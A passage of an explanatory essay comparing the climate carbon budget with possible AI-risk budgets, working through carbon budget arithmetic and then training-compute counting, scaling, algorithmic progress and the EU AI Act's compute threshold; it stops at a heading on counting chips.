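# Whether AI Risk Has an Equivalent of the Carbon Budget

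## How a carbon budget is calculated and what an AI version would need

A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people can emit while keeping global warming below a chosen level with a stated probability. Climate scientists can calculate one because warming rises almost in proportion to the total CO2 people have emitted. A temperature limit therefore sets a limit on total emissions, and dividing the budget by annual emissions gives the number of years it would last at that rate.

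Artificial intelligence (AI) has no accepted equivalent of the carbon budget. Many researchers and officials fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because people lose control of it. A budget would help them by giving them one quantity to count and a total that the world should not exceed. Such a budget can exist only if something in AI development accumulates and increases the danger as it does so, roughly as CO2 does. How close the similarity must be depends on which features of CO2 the carbon budget relies on.

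### Why warming follows total emissions

Climate science distinguishes stocks from flows. A stock is a quantity that builds up and remains, such as the CO2 in the atmosphere. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as a year's emissions. If yearly CO2 emissions were halved, the stock would keep growing, though more slowly, and the planet would keep warming.

*Frequently Asked Questions*, which Allan, Arias and colleagues wrote for the latest full assessment by the IPCC (the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change), reports that over six decades, an average of about 44 percent of each year's emissions stayed in the air. Plants, soils and the oceans took up the rest. The share left in the air held roughly steady even though emissions kept growing.

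Even if a steady share of emissions stayed in the air, warming would not rise in a straight line with emissions, because each extra tonne of CO2 traps slightly less heat than the one before. The CO2 already in the air absorbs much of the radiation that the new gas could absorb. But Allan and colleagues expect land and oceans to take up a smaller share of emissions if emissions keep rising, which would leave more of each later tonne in the air. These effects roughly offset each other, so the warming per tonne is nearly constant.

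Warming rises nearly in proportion to the total CO2 emitted to date. Climate scientists call the warming per unit of CO2 the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE. The central estimate is 0.45 °C per 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes) of CO2, with a likely range of about 0.27 to 0.63 °C. The IPCC gives that range as 1.0 to 2.3 °C per 1,000 Gt of carbon, and a tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of CO2.

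Researchers estimate TCRE partly by running climate models in which CO2 is the only input that changes. Jones, Friedlingstein and colleagues (2025), in *TCRE and ZEC Assessment Workshop*, recommend either of two experiments. In one, emissions continue at a steady rate until they total 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. In the other, CO2 concentration rises by 1 percent a year. They describe TCRE as mostly independent of the emissions scenario, which makes a budget possible.

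A carbon budget also depends on how much the temperature changes after emissions stop, which is called the zero emissions commitment. The oceans take a long time to warm, so the CO2 already in the air tends to keep raising the temperature for years. Meanwhile, land and oceans keep absorbing CO2, which tends to lower the temperature. The IPCC's central estimate for the commitment is zero, meaning that warming roughly stops when net emissions reach zero, with people removing as much CO2 as they emit. If the commitment were large and positive, a world that stopped emitting on the day it reached its temperature limit would still exceed it.

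The estimate of zero is uncertain. Jones and colleagues describe the commitment as a fine balance between strong opposing effects, not a fundamental physical property of the climate. It varies with the time since emissions stopped and with how warm the world already is. In one NASA model it becomes increasingly negative at higher levels of warming, but other models give different results.

### The calculation

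Every year a large group of climate scientists recalculates how much of the budget remains. The June 2026 edition comes from Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, who combine five inputs:

- the warming that people have already caused, as an average over the latest decade: 1.24 °C for 2016–2025;
- TCRE: 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt;
- the zero emissions commitment: zero in the central estimate;
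- the warming still to come from gases and particles other than CO2: 0.10 °C;
- an allowance for feedbacks that the other inputs leave out, such as carbon escaping from thawing permafrost: 7 Gt.

For a limit of 1.5 °C, the remaining warming is 1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16 °C. Dividing by 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt gives about 360 Gt. Because the 1.24 °C is a ten-year average, this allowance is counted from the middle of those ten years. People emitted another 213 Gt between then and the end of 2025. Subtracting that and the 7 Gt for feedbacks leaves about 140 Gt.

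Forster and colleagues publish a budget of 130 Gt, counted from the start of 2026, for a 50 percent chance of staying under 1.5 °C. Their figure differs slightly from the sum here because the temperatures in the sum are rounded to two decimals. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt, a hundredth of a degree corresponds to about 22 Gt. If the remaining warming were 0.157 °C instead of 0.16 °C, the answer would be 129 Gt.

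At 42 Gt a year, a budget of 130 Gt lasts a little more than three years. Forster and colleagues compare this with the temperature trend. Human-caused warming stood at 1.37 °C in 2025 and has been rising by 0.27 °C a decade, so it would reach 1.5 °C around 2030. The two dates differ by about a year. They expect some mismatch, because other gases and delayed warming from past emissions do not follow cumulative CO2 emissions exactly.

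### How firm the figure is

The published budget was also 130 Gt a year earlier, although the world emitted about 42 Gt in between. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), which presents the same data to the public, the latest reassessment found a smaller rise in human-caused warming than scientists had expected, and this largely offset the year's emissions.

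The stated probability matters even more. For an 83 percent chance of staying under 1.5 °C, Climate Change Tracker gives 30 Gt, less than one year of emissions. Using the top of the likely range for TCRE, 0.63 °C per 1,000 Gt, in the same calculation reduces the 360 Gt to about 255 Gt, and subtracting the same 220 Gt leaves about 35 Gt. These probabilities cover only the uncertainty in TCRE. When Forster and colleagues add the uncertainty in the zero emissions commitment, in other gases and in feedbacks, the budget for a low temperature limit at high likelihood turns negative. A negative budget means the world is already committed to passing the limit unless people later remove CO2 from the air.

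Gases other than CO2 can raise or lower the remaining carbon budget by about 200 Gt, which is more than the budget itself. Forster and colleagues assume that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane emissions by about 50 percent, nitrous oxide by about 20 percent and sulphur dioxide by about 80 percent. Without the methane and nitrous oxide cuts, the CO2 budget would be smaller. The budget therefore depends partly on a forecast of what farmers, gas companies and governments will do.

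Different teams also estimate different budgets. The Global Carbon Project, an international network that tracks emissions, put the budget at 170 Gt from January 2026 in *Key Targets 2025* (2025). The 130 Gt estimate has the same starting date, and the difference is about a year of emissions. The project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), published on 10 November, replaced the 170 Gt figure with 150 Gt. That is only 20 Gt lower, although the paper projects emissions of 43.3 Gt for the year.

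Forster and colleagues also compare their figure with the IPCC's budget from the start of 2020 and find a fall of about 370 Gt. Emissions account for about 250 Gt of it. The rest, roughly a third, reflects changes in the estimate, mostly from better models of aerosols, the fine particles from burning fuel that reflect sunlight and hide some of the warming. As countries clean up their air, that hidden warming appears, and newer models estimate that there is more of it.

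These revisions all concern how large the carbon budget is. None of them casts doubt on there being one, so I think the concept is sound enough to copy.

 

An error of 200 Gt exceeds the remaining budget for 1.5 °C but is about a fifth of the 1,055 Gt that the Global Carbon Project gave for 2 °C. An AI budget could still work with errors of that kind, but only if its total had a fixed relation to harm.

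### Five tests for a budget

The carbon calculation works because of five properties, and each gives a test for any quantity that someone proposes to budget.

1. Interchangeable units: a unit counts the same whoever produces it.
2. Persistence: what people add stays.
3. Path independence: the outcome depends on the total reached and not on when or how fast the world reached it.
4. A stable conversion rate: one more unit brings the same harm, or the same capability to cause harm, now and later. For CO2 the conversion rate is TCRE.
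5. Measurability: someone can count the quantity accurately enough, and soon enough, to act on the count.

A quantity can persist without being path independent. Money in a savings account persists, but the balance depends on when the saver deposited it, because early deposits earn more interest. Whether a bridge collapses depends on the total load and not on the order in which the lorries arrive, but the first hundred tonnes do nothing and one more tonne may bring it down. The conversion rate from load to damage is very uneven, yet engineers can still post a weight limit if they know the breaking point and it doesn't change. A conversion rate that drifts over time is a bigger problem for a budget than an uneven one, because it makes last year's limit wrong.

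CO2 passes all five tests, though not perfectly. A tonne from a cement works in Vietnam warms the planet as much as a tonne from a car in Norway, which is why governments can let emitters trade permits. Clearing a forest changes the land surface as well as releasing CO2, but Jones and colleagues ignore such side effects as a first approximation.

Path independence holds for some outcomes better than others. It holds best for temperature, and only within limits. If the world exceeds its carbon budget, it could later remove the excess CO2 from the air. Forster and colleagues consider the cooling from removal about equal to the warming from emission when the excess is small, but less reliably so when it is large. Other damage depends more on the path. Allan and colleagues point out that a temporary overshoot causes additional changes, in permafrost and sea level for instance, that take decades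 to many centuries to reverse.

CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are measured much more accurately than those from land use. Forster and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 8 percent for fossil fuels and industry and about 70 percent for changes in land use. Estimates of past emissions are also revised. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the latest edition of the Global Carbon Project's accounts raised its estimates of historical fossil emissions by about 0.3 Gt a year, largely because new research found that cement reabsorbs less CO2 than scientists had thought. Differences in definitions create a larger discrepancy, which can persist even when measurements are accurate. For 2023, the sum of countries' own greenhouse gas inventories is 10.6 Gt (CO2-equivalent) below the scientists' total of 56.3 Gt, mainly because governments count the extra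 growth of managed forests as their own removal of carbon, while scientists count most of it as natural.

### Methane, a gas without a budget

Methane, the second-largest contributor to warming, does not stay in the atmosphere long enough to have a budget like carbon's. It traps heat more efficiently than CO2 but fades from the atmosphere after a few decades. Suppose for simplicity that every tonne vanished exactly 20 years after its release. A world that emitted one tonne a year would have 20 tonnes in the air after 20 years and still have 20 tonnes after 200, because each new tonne would replace an old one. Total emissions would have grown tenfold while the amount in the air stayed the same. Holding methane's warming at a given level therefore requires a limit on yearly emissions, and a cap on the total ever emitted would not be useful.

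Governments and companies often convert methane into "CO2 equivalent" to get a single number. Carbon Brief's *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026), an article by three climate scientists in Zurich, compares this to asking how much spaghetti equals a chicken. That answer depends on whether one cares about calories, protein or cost, and the answer for methane depends on the time horizon. A 20-year horizon makes cutting methane look urgent, while a 100-year horizon gives more weight to long-term warming. A third method, based on changes in the rate of emissions, lets a country with very modest cuts describe its remaining methane as causing no additional warming.

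The scientists propose handling the two gases separately. They set a limit on peak warming, take the existing net-zero targets for CO2 as given, and work out how far methane must fall. They find that without any cuts in methane, peak warming exceeds 1.85 °C even if countries meet the most ambitious of their net-zero targets. Carbon budget calculations similarly subtract 0.10 °C for other gases before counting any CO2. A short-lived source of harm can therefore be deducted from a budget without having a budget of its own. Things in AI that wear out or go out of use could need the same treatment.

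### What would replace tonnes and degrees

An AI budget needs something to count in place of tonnes and something to limit in place of degrees. The things to count all relate to how developers make and use AI models. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers find the numbers through training, in which computers run the model on enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the numbers slightly to improve its outputs.

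Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Running the finished model is called inference, and each run takes more operations. Once training has produced the model file, its owner can copy it cheaply and run many copies at the same time, so training compute is a poor predictor of how much work the model will do.

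Possible things to count in an AI budget include training compute, the chips and algorithms available for a future training run, frontier capability, and the AI systems in use. Frontier capability is the capability of the most advanced system that exists at a given time. Capability means the difficulty of the tasks a model completes and how reliably it completes them.

An AI budget is difficult to define in terms of harm because the catastrophes people want to prevent have not happened and may never happen. Warming is a matter of degree, and the world has already warmed by 1.37 °C. An AI catastrophe would either occur or not, so a budget would limit its probability.

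The standard tool for this is the hazard rate: the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Call it h, and call S the probability that no catastrophe has happened so far. In a short time dt, S falls by h × S × dt, because a first catastrophe can happen only if none has happened already. Anything that shrinks in proportion to its own size falls exponentially, so S = e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over time. The probability of catastrophe is whatever is left over:

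P = 1 − e^(−H)

If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month for a year, then H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P = 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because a first catastrophe can happen only once. A second year at the same rate adds another 0.12 to H but only about 10 percentage points to P. H is therefore the better quantity for tracking a budget, because it adds up over time as tonnes of emissions do.

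An AI budget on the carbon model would then need a rate for converting the counted quantity into cumulative hazard, H. The rate could be expressed per unit of training compute, per month spent with systems of a given capability (a state hazard), or per step by which the frontier advances (a step hazard). Climate scientists can compare their conversion rate with the warming since the late nineteenth century. AI has caused no catastrophe of this kind, so there is no record of catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. It would have to come from theoretical argument, smaller accidents or expert judgement, and years without a catastrophe might do little to reveal a tenfold error.

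## Counting the compute used to train AI models

Training compute is the obvious quantity to try first because lawmakers already use it. Under the European Union's AI Act, stricter rules apply to a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) once its developer uses more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, to train it. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, presumes that a model above this threshold matches the most advanced ones and could do harm on a large scale. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

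### Two ways of counting

Developers can count operations from the hardware or from the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, describes both methods.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips used, the number of seconds they ran, each chip's peak operations per second, and the fraction of that peak achieved. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so language-model training typically reaches 20 to 60 percent of the peak. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers, gives the example of an image-generating model that took 200,000 chip-hours, or 720 million chip-seconds. At a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50 percent utilisation, that is about 10^23 FLOP.

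The other method starts from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and from its training data, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with about 15.6 trillion training tokens. A longer calculation that allows for some very long training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

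The two methods agree fairly well. For 23 models with enough published detail to apply both, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of the product), which would usually lie within about 20 percent of either. The Commission lets developers choose their method and accepts a 30 percent margin of error. Training compute can therefore be measured less accurately than fossil CO2 emissions but more accurately than land-use emissions, so it comes close to passing the measurability test. Developers know their own figures, but few publish them, and outsiders adding up the world's training compute have to estimate many of the entries.

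### What "cumulative" includes

The Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. This is a much narrower measure than cumulative CO2 emissions, because developers add up the compute used in each stage of making one model, and nobody adds up the total across models. A company that trains twenty models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each uses 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in all, eighteen times the threshold, but none of the models crosses it.

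Even for one model, people disagree about which stages to include in the total. Most models go through pre-training, in which they learn to predict enormous amounts of text, and then smaller rounds of further training called fine-tuning or post-training. Developers may also use other models to help train the new one. Some write training text, called synthetic data. In distillation, the new model trains on the outputs of an existing, usually larger model, called its parent. Reward models score a model's answers so that training can favour the good ones.

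The Commission's general rule is that developers count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues propose a tighter rule, under which developers count only the compute that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model, and leave out whatever another developer could reuse.

| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
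|---|---|---|
| Updates to the model's own parameters | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including samples the developer discards | Does not count if reusable |
| Generating public synthetic data | Need not count | Does not count |
| Training the parent used in distillation | Need not count | Does not count |
| Training a separate reward model | Need not count | Does not count, unless the two models train each other |
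| Research experiments and discarded runs | Need not count | Does not count |
| Combining ten models of 10^25 FLOP each | Appears to count as 10^26 | Counts as 10^25 |

The counts in the last row differ tenfold for the same model. Erben and colleagues prefer to count only the largest member's compute, rather than the sum, because combining models mostly reuses capabilities the models already have. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this by hiding compute in many slightly smaller models, and say they would reconsider if anyone did.

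It is harder to tell which compute counts in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training updates strengthen whatever led to a good score. The Commission's annex on counting does not mention the method. The updates clearly count under the general rule, and the attempts probably do too, since running the model to produce them contributes to its capabilities. The attempts can account for nearly all of the compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the updates would miss more than 99 percent of the compute.

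At the other extreme, some training steps use too little compute for any threshold to register. Erben and colleagues calculate that one round of preference training on Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original Llama model. That round raised Tülu's average score in the developers' tests from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of steps that together use less than 20 percent of the total compute, unless a regulator asks for it.

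These exclusions make sense for a rule about single models, but they leave a gap in any world total. Nobody counts the compute used for research experiments. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) assume that only 40 percent of the compute used for AI in 2025 and 2026 goes into training models for release, falling to 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and inference.

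### Adding up the world's training runs

If a reliable world total of training compute existed, one hundred training runs of 10^25 FLOP would add as much to it as a single run of 10^27 FLOP. The carbon budget depends on this kind of equivalence between CO2 emissions. The equivalence fails for AI because scaling laws relate a model's performance to the compute used in its own training run.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is a measure of error: it is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, for how loss falls as developers use more compute. A common form is

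loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

where C is the training compute of one run, the floor is error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b come from the experiments. The exponent b is small. With b = 0.05, an illustrative value close to those in early work on language models, and ignoring the floor, a hundred times more compute multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79. Cutting the error by a fifth may sound like a poor return on a hundredfold increase, but modest reductions in loss have gone with large gains in what models can do.

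C in the formula is the compute of one training run. Each of the hundred smaller models ends up with the loss of a 10^25 model, and training the other ninety-nine does not lower it. Combining the models afterwards helps only a little. A developer can send each question to whichever model handles it best, and Erben and colleagues accept that the group then does better than any single model, but they don't expect it to gain capabilities that every model in it lacks. Merging the parameters of several models into one also generally brings diminishing returns.

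The largest training run's share of the yearly total has varied widely. Kumar and Manning use a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research institute. The models released in 2023 took a total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, of which Google's Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10^25, or 37 percent. The largest model's share was 15 percent in 2022 and about 78 percent in 2018. With shares that different, two years with the same total could have largest runs that differ in size by a factor of five.

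The hundred smaller runs could still be more dangerous. If a 10^25 model were already good enough to help someone build a weapon, then a hundred of them, held by a hundred companies, would create a hundred chances for theft or misuse, and the cumulative hazard H could be far higher than for one such model. But a 10^27 model might be able to do something that none of the hundred can. Which case is worse depends on how steeply danger rises with capability and on how many people have access, and the world total of training compute measures neither.

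Another problem is how fast training compute grows. Kumar and Manning find that the total in the database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. At that rate, the latest year accounts for 1 − 1/6.3, or 84 percent, of all the compute ever used. A budget ten times as large as all the compute used to date would last about 15 months, because 6.3^1.25 is 10. At the 4.1-fold growth they use for their forecast, it would last about 20 months. The 2 °C carbon budget, by contrast, is about 25 years of current emissions. If a regulator set the compute limit ten times too high, the world would reach it little more than a year late, but even a correct limit would be reached with very little warning.

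### From compute to loss, capability and risk

Counting compute is useful to a regulator only if it helps predict danger. The regulator has to infer loss from compute, capability from loss, and risk from capability, and each inference is weaker than the one before.

Compute predicts loss well. Among 231 language models that Epoch AI collected, larger training runs have clearly lower loss. But a scaling law applies when developers increase data and parameters in the right proportion to compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, cites estimates that developers will run out of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if datasets keep growing at recent rates. Synthetic and private data could postpone that.

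Scaling laws describe pre-training, whereas the EU count includes everything before release. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) object to the wider count for this reason, as they see no empirical basis for relating a model's abilities to the sum of pre-training and later training.

The relationship between loss and capability is less regular. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, early versions scored close to zero on tests of addition, subtraction and multiplication, then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Researchers call this emergence and dispute whether it is real. Critics attribute the jumps to how the tests are scored. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right with probability p, it solves the whole problem with probability p^10. As p rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.9, the success rate goes from 0.1 percent to 35 percent, which looks like a sudden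 new ability on a chart.

The critics are probably right about many of the charts, but that should not reassure regulators much. A cyberattack or a ten-step recipe for a pathogen succeeds or fails as a whole. If success depends on getting every step right, the jump is real for safety purposes.

Developers can also improve a particular capability with very little compute. Erben and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80 percent of them. Later, researchers used well-chosen synthetic data to raise the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 percent. The extra training took roughly 2 percent as much compute as the original training. Such small models seem to lack the broad reasoning of larger ones. Compute therefore predicts average performance over many tasks reasonably well but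 performance on any one task poorly. This is a problem for a regulator worried about biological weapons, who cares about a few tasks.

Capability is also an uncertain guide to risk. Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models do more damage when people misuse them and, because people rely on them more, when they fail. But a given capability can become less dangerous over time as defenders get better tools and institutions learn to cope. Erben and colleagues call the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk poorly understood.

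For CO2, the departures from a straight line roughly cancel out. Nobody knows of a similar cancellation for AI, so the errors at each step accumulate.

### What a FLOP buys

Even if compute could be linked perfectly to risk, the link would have to stay constant over time, as the warming per tonne of CO2 nearly does. But a FLOP in 2026 produces far more capability than one did in 1990, or even in 2023, because developers keep finding better data, training methods and model designs. Researchers call this gain algorithmic progress and express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year.

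Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A developer in 2026 trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. By 2029 another developer can train an equally capable model with 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is well under the threshold, so the presumption doesn't apply to the second model.

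Three is a round number, and the true factor is uncertain. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research on image classifiers and earlier language models, now mainly of historical interest, that found algorithmic progress doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. In 2025, Erben and colleagues judged that training compute, which was growing four- to fivefold a year, was still outpacing algorithmic efficiency, though they rated the uncertainty as high. If they are right, the factor is below about five, but they give no point estimate.

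| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute that matches a 10^26 run after three years | Time until a match needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (older research) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 30 months |
| 3-fold (worked example) | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 4-fold (lower end of the ceiling) | 1.6 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 5-fold (upper end of the ceiling) | 8 × 10^23 | 17 months |

At any of the rates in the table, a capability that took ten times the EU's compute threshold to train would take less than the threshold within two and a half years. Getting a better estimate is expensive because researchers would have to retrain very large models with one improvement removed at a time. Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU's regulators fund targeted experiments of this kind.

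One remedy is to budget "effective compute", meaning FLOP multiplied by an efficiency factor relative to some base year. If efficiency tripled every year, then to hold the effective compute of the largest run constant, a regulator would have to cut the FLOP cap by two-thirds annually, from 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^25, then 1.1 × 10^25, then 3.7 × 10^24. Heim and Koessler regard effective compute as a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. The scheme would depend on the efficiency factor, which is poorly known. In the table, the 2.5-fold and 5-fold assumptions differ by a factor of eight after three years.

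Algorithmic progress is at least gradual, most of the time. Other changes can alter what a FLOP buys within a single model's life.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They put the compute used for fine-tuning at about 1 percent of that used for pre-training, and at 14 percent in the most compute-intensive large case they knew of. Developers have since used more compute for post-training. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of its compute budget for R1, a model for step-by-step reasoning, on post-training, and they say they would not have foreseen this a year earlier.

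Reasoning models do some of their work at the time of use, and the compute for it counts as inference, not training. These models, of which OpenAI's o1 was an early commercial example, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and they generally do better on hard problems when they write more steps. At two operations per parameter, a model with 400 billion active parameters uses 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes. A thousand-token answer takes 8 × 10^14 FLOP, and a million tokens of reasoning take 8 × 10^17. The longer answer uses a thousand times as much compute, but the model's training compute doesn't change. It would take 12.5 million of the longer answers to use as much compute as one training run at the EU threshold.

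The EU count stops when the developer releases the model, so it excludes the compute used for inference after release. A regulator could add inference to a world total, but most of that inference would be for tasks like recipes, spreadsheets and homework. The total would not show how much compute a given user used on one dangerous question.

Distillation creates a different gap. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 400 billion parameters using 10^26 FLOP. It then uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens of private training text with that model, and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train a new model with 20 billion parameters on the text. Under the Commission's guidelines, the new model's count is about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold, although much of its ability comes from the parent's training run. A world total would handle this somewhat better, since it would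 already include the parent. But each further copy or descendant would add almost nothing to the total, however widely people used it.

The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. An experimental design called BitNet replaces the usual multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues estimate from its energy use that the 6 in the formula for training compute could drop to as little as 0.16. Two developers could then train comparable models and report figures up to 38 times apart, depending on how each counted.

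All these changes let people get more capability from less counted compute, so a fixed limit in FLOP becomes looser every year.

### The European threshold and its review

Almost everyone who wants to change the EU's training-compute threshold wants to raise it, because the number of models above it is growing so fast. A regulator could also lower it.

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP of training compute. They project the world's AI compute forward and assign a share of it to training models for release. They divide that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times larger received roughly ten times as much compute in total, and count the models above each threshold. When they published the forecast, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed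 10^26. The forecast's 90 percent intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. Some of these models would fall outside EU law, for instance because their developers never offer them in Europe.

The forecast is sensitive to its assumptions. Erben and colleagues' projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 have confidence intervals that together span 25 to 2,007 models, though the direction of the trend is much less uncertain than the number of models.

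Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. It covers a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with hardly any trend.

Erben and colleagues would similarly use the threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which a regulator could then examine properly. They recommend raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They argue that a regulator has a limited number of experts, and that many models above the current threshold belong to previous generations that probably pose no systemic risk.

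Their advice is sensible for deciding whom to inspect, but it makes the threshold quite unlike a budget. The Commission would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve to keep covering models of a fixed capability, but raise it as the largest runs grow to keep covering the top 20. A threshold that rises with the largest runs doesn't limit their compute, just as the 1.5 °C budget would be useless if scientists enlarged it each year to keep the same number of countries inside.

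The Act obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology requires it, which the Commission can do by a delegated act, without reopening the law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states on the update that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies the extra duties, and AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026, an internal Commission note apparently included the threshold review in the year's work, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

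By April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described it as a product of 2023 and expected tens of models to pass it within months. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A panel of independent scientists who advise on enforcement met in Brussels on 23 November. The panel's first topics, listed in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, include evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control. The threshold is not listed, but that is weak evidence of whether it will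 change, because the Commission makes that decision.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the best case for keeping compute in the law. They concede that it is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, but argue that a regulator needs some way to decide which models to look at, and that every better proxy is available too late or costs too much to measure. A regulator can test a model for dangerous capabilities only once it exists, and nobody knows before release how many people will use it. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. A developer that uses less compute to avoid regulation generally ends up with a weaker model.

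A training-compute threshold could serve as an initial filter. Exceeding it would trigger a notification, tests and a risk assessment, and the results would determine which precautions the developer must take. Precautions could also apply as soon as a model exceeded the threshold, as long as the regulator could lift them if they proved unnecessary.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker had criticised compute thresholds earlier in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale, and that a fixed number written into law may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that some of these problems are real, but reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of the thresholds and misdescribes the regulations that contain them.

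Much of what has happened since supports Hooker on the facts. Post-training takes a larger share of compute than Heim and Koessler assumed when they advised counting pre-training alone, and reasoning at the time of use has weakened the link between training compute and capability. Within a year of the Act coming into force, the EU was debating whether its threshold was out of date. Heim and Koessler anticipated some of this, and their executive summary recommends updating thresholds and adding other measures.

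On the policy question, though, their reply mostly succeeds. A crude number can work tolerably well as a filter because the EU built in ways to correct its mistakes. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can argue that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission can agree and lift the extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Correcting the first kind of mistake takes some paperwork, while correcting the second depends on the regulator noticing the model.

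A budget would depend on the compute count much more than a filter does, because the count would decide whether the next training run may go ahead, not just which models get a closer look. Heim and Koessler explicitly advise against letting compute alone determine what measures a developer must take. Case-by-case corrections could not fix a world total either. A distilled model trained with 10^24 FLOP would use a thousandth of a 10^27 FLOP budget whether it was harmless or the most dangerous model in the world.

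## Counting the chips and algorithms available for a future training run

A distilled model adds little to a count of past training, but training and running it still take chips. The world's stock of AI chips is therefore the next quantity to consider as a possible equivalent of the carbon budget. Adding up chips across owners makes more sense than adding up training runs, because a company that rents a second cluster can use both for the same research. Chips also last for years, and outsiders can count them roughly. The main difference from CO2 is that a chip does no harm until someone puts it to a harmful use, whereas a tonne of emitted CO2 warms the planet whatever anyone does next.

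Researchers call unused potential of this kind an overhang. A compute overhang consists of chips that nobody is yet using to build more capable AI. An algorithm overhang consists of better methods that developers know but don't use. Both grow when an agreement stops development while chip factories and researchers keep working.

### How many chips there are

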